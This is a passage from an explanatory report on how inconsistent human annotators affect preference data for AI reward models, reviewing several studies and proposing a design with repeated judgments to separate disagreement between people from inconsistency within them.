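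For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers had selected only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so this average does not estimate how inconsistent people usually are. People in PRISM also rate replies within conversations, so earlier messages may explain some of the differences.

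The cases are more useful as illustrations of why ratings change. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this and 24 other cases as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real preference to report. They attributed 14 cases to preferences that people construct on the spot. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive, and one person rated it 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. In the last case, the person seemed to have a real but unsettled view. These categories resemble the earlier examples of people who answer at random, choose probabilistically or misreport. However, the researchers inferred the categories from the content of each exchange, and they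 acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same ratings.

#### Do inconsistent annotators change the result?

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the less consistent annotators shared the others' view and only made more random errors, their average rating should not be this much lower.

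However, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeats of the same prompt. They divided the variation in a person's ratings within the theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who considers some privacy questions dangerous and others harmless may therefore score as inconsistent without ever contradicting themselves. That person may well also be more lenient on average than someone who rates the whole theme as dangerous.

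The reversals also came from simulated panels of five annotators, in which a close vote can easily change. In the appendix, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that filtering brings the verdicts closer to what people really think. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

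They discuss several other explanations for their findings, including inattention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it depends on the wording and content of the prompt. That makes pure carelessness unlikely, although such checks can miss milder lapses. They also consider whether errors average out in large datasets, and answer that errors in a consistent direction will not.

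A third objection is that existing methods could handle the problem by giving each annotator and item its own noise parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this would blur the distinction between a person with no preference and a person whose preference depends on the wording, and that the two need different treatment. For example, a developer might drop the first person's answer but ask the second person a better question. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets.

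All of this evidence concerns ratings, and ratings can be less stable than choices. Someone in a generous mood may score both answers 20 points higher than usual and still prefer the same one. But when two answers are nearly tied, a small change in the rating of one can reverse the choice between them.

### Asking the same people in a different way

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, study something closer to pairwise choices. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released, with two students judging each pair. Each student judged the same answers in two formats. In one, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose the better one or neither.

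When choosing directly, two different students gave the same verdict 59% of the time. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, so students agreed with themselves across the two formats about as often as they agreed with each other when choosing directly. They were less likely to contradict themselves, however. A student's choice and ratings favoured opposite answers in 12% of cases, compared with 19% for the direct choices of two different students. In the remaining mismatches, one of the two verdicts was no preference.

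Students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was only 0.2. If the pairs themselves were ambiguous, students should have disagreed about the same ones in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual answers, and that the two formats measure different things.

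This is plausible, especially because the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. But ordinary inconsistency would also produce low agreement between formats and would make different pairs look ambiguous each time. To tell these explanations apart, the students would have had to judge some pairs twice in the same format.

### Tests that allow people to differ

Economists often have pooled choices from many people and want to know whether the choices fit a theory of individual behaviour. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, warns that differences between people can look like difficulty in comparing options. In one snack experiment, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. One person with these choice probabilities would violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires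 KitKat to be chosen over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. The pooled figures could therefore suggest that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, even if the pattern came only from differences between participants.

A population in which nobody ever wavers can produce the same figures:

| Fixed ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
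| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si's test checks whether pooled choices could be an average over people who each satisfy a given model, allowing for sampling error. In the snack data and an experiment on the similarity of images, differences between people were enough to explain the apparent failures of transitivity, and explained them better than the difficulty of comparing options did.

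Pooled data can rule out some explanations. Suppose a is chosen over b with probability 0.9, and b over c with probability 0.9, but a over c with probability only 0.6. Si shows that no mixture of people whose choices depend only on utilities could produce this pattern, but one person who finds a and c hard to compare could. Even when differences between people fit the data, each person may still be inconsistent. Si's model also allows individuals to choose randomly, so it cannot replace asking each person the same question several times.

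O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show how much more researchers can learn by linking answers from the same person. They examined experiments in which people either chose between two lotteries or stated what one was worth to them. People often seem more cautious when choosing. Stable preferences can produce this pattern if people differ and their answers are noisy, though some researchers take it as evidence that people have no stable preferences. Using only the proportions of cautious answers, O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of experiments in two large collections were consistent with stable preferences.

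In one of the collections, the same people had answered both kinds of question. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's answers, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Most of the evidence against stability was not visible in the proportions alone. The stronger test assumes that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, so a rejection could mean that this assumption is wrong. It also tests whether preferences are stable between two ways of asking, as in the study of student annotators, rather than over time.

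### A design for collecting the data

A developer who plans to collect 50,000 comparisons from 100 annotators could set aside 200 pairs and have ten people judge each pair twice. That is 4,000 judgments, or 8% of the total, and each annotator would repeat 20 pairs. Every record needs an annotator identifier (which can be anonymous), the date and the order of the answers on the screen.

This resembles the cheapest scheme that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, in which 5% to 8% of each annotator's items are repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is too few to judge individuals, but the match rate over all 2,000 repeats has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so it is precise enough to estimate how much of the variation lies within people on average.

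Half of the 200 pairs should be a random sample. The other half should be pairs that were nearly tied in a pilot study with other annotators, because the maximal lottery is most sensitive to pairs whose margin could change sign. The developer should analyse the two halves separately, because self-consistency on easy pairs is weak evidence of self-consistency on close ones.

The repeats should vary in three ways:

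- **Gap.** Half come later on the same day and half at least two weeks later. The comparison shows whether people hold a preference for a while and then change it, though better memory will also raise the match rate on the same day.
- **Order.** The two answers swap places on half of the repeats. Suppose everyone clicks the first answer without reading 20% of the time and otherwise reports a settled preference. They would match themselves on 84% of repeats in the same order and 80% in the reverse order. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias toward either position in its annotators' judgments, so the gap may be small for people who read carefully.
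- **Ties.** A random half of the annotators can call a pair a tie, and the rest have to choose. Keeping the same rule for both of a person's answers avoids mistaking a change of format for a change of mind.

Logging how annotators read would also help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that annotators who went back and forth between the answers at least twice disagreed with each other more often, so this rereading may be an easy way to detect indecision. For pairs with low match rates, the developer could pay some annotators to judge them again with more time and a checklist. If most of the inconsistency comes from mistakes, their answers should converge.

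For a pair with P(a≻b) = 0.55, the results would favour different readings:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| People nearly always match themselves, even weeks later | A share of people, with 55% who prefer a and 45% who prefer b |
| People match themselves on the same day but only about half the time weeks later | One person's changing preferences, if memory does not explain the same-day matches |
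| People match themselves about half the time at any gap, and many call the pair a tie | Random choice by people with weak preferences or none |
| People match themselves about half the time and rarely call a tie, but nearly all pick a when they have more time | A shared preference that mistakes had hidden |
| A preference model outputs 0.55, but the votes on the pair are far from 55% | An error in the model's estimate |

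The last row requires the developer to keep the 200 pairs out of the model's training data. With only ten people per pair, checking groups of pairs with similar outputs is also safer than judging the model on any one pair.

Many pairs will probably show both disagreement between people and inconsistency within them. If P is 0.55 and people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, then by the formula about 60% of the variation is between people and 40% is within them.
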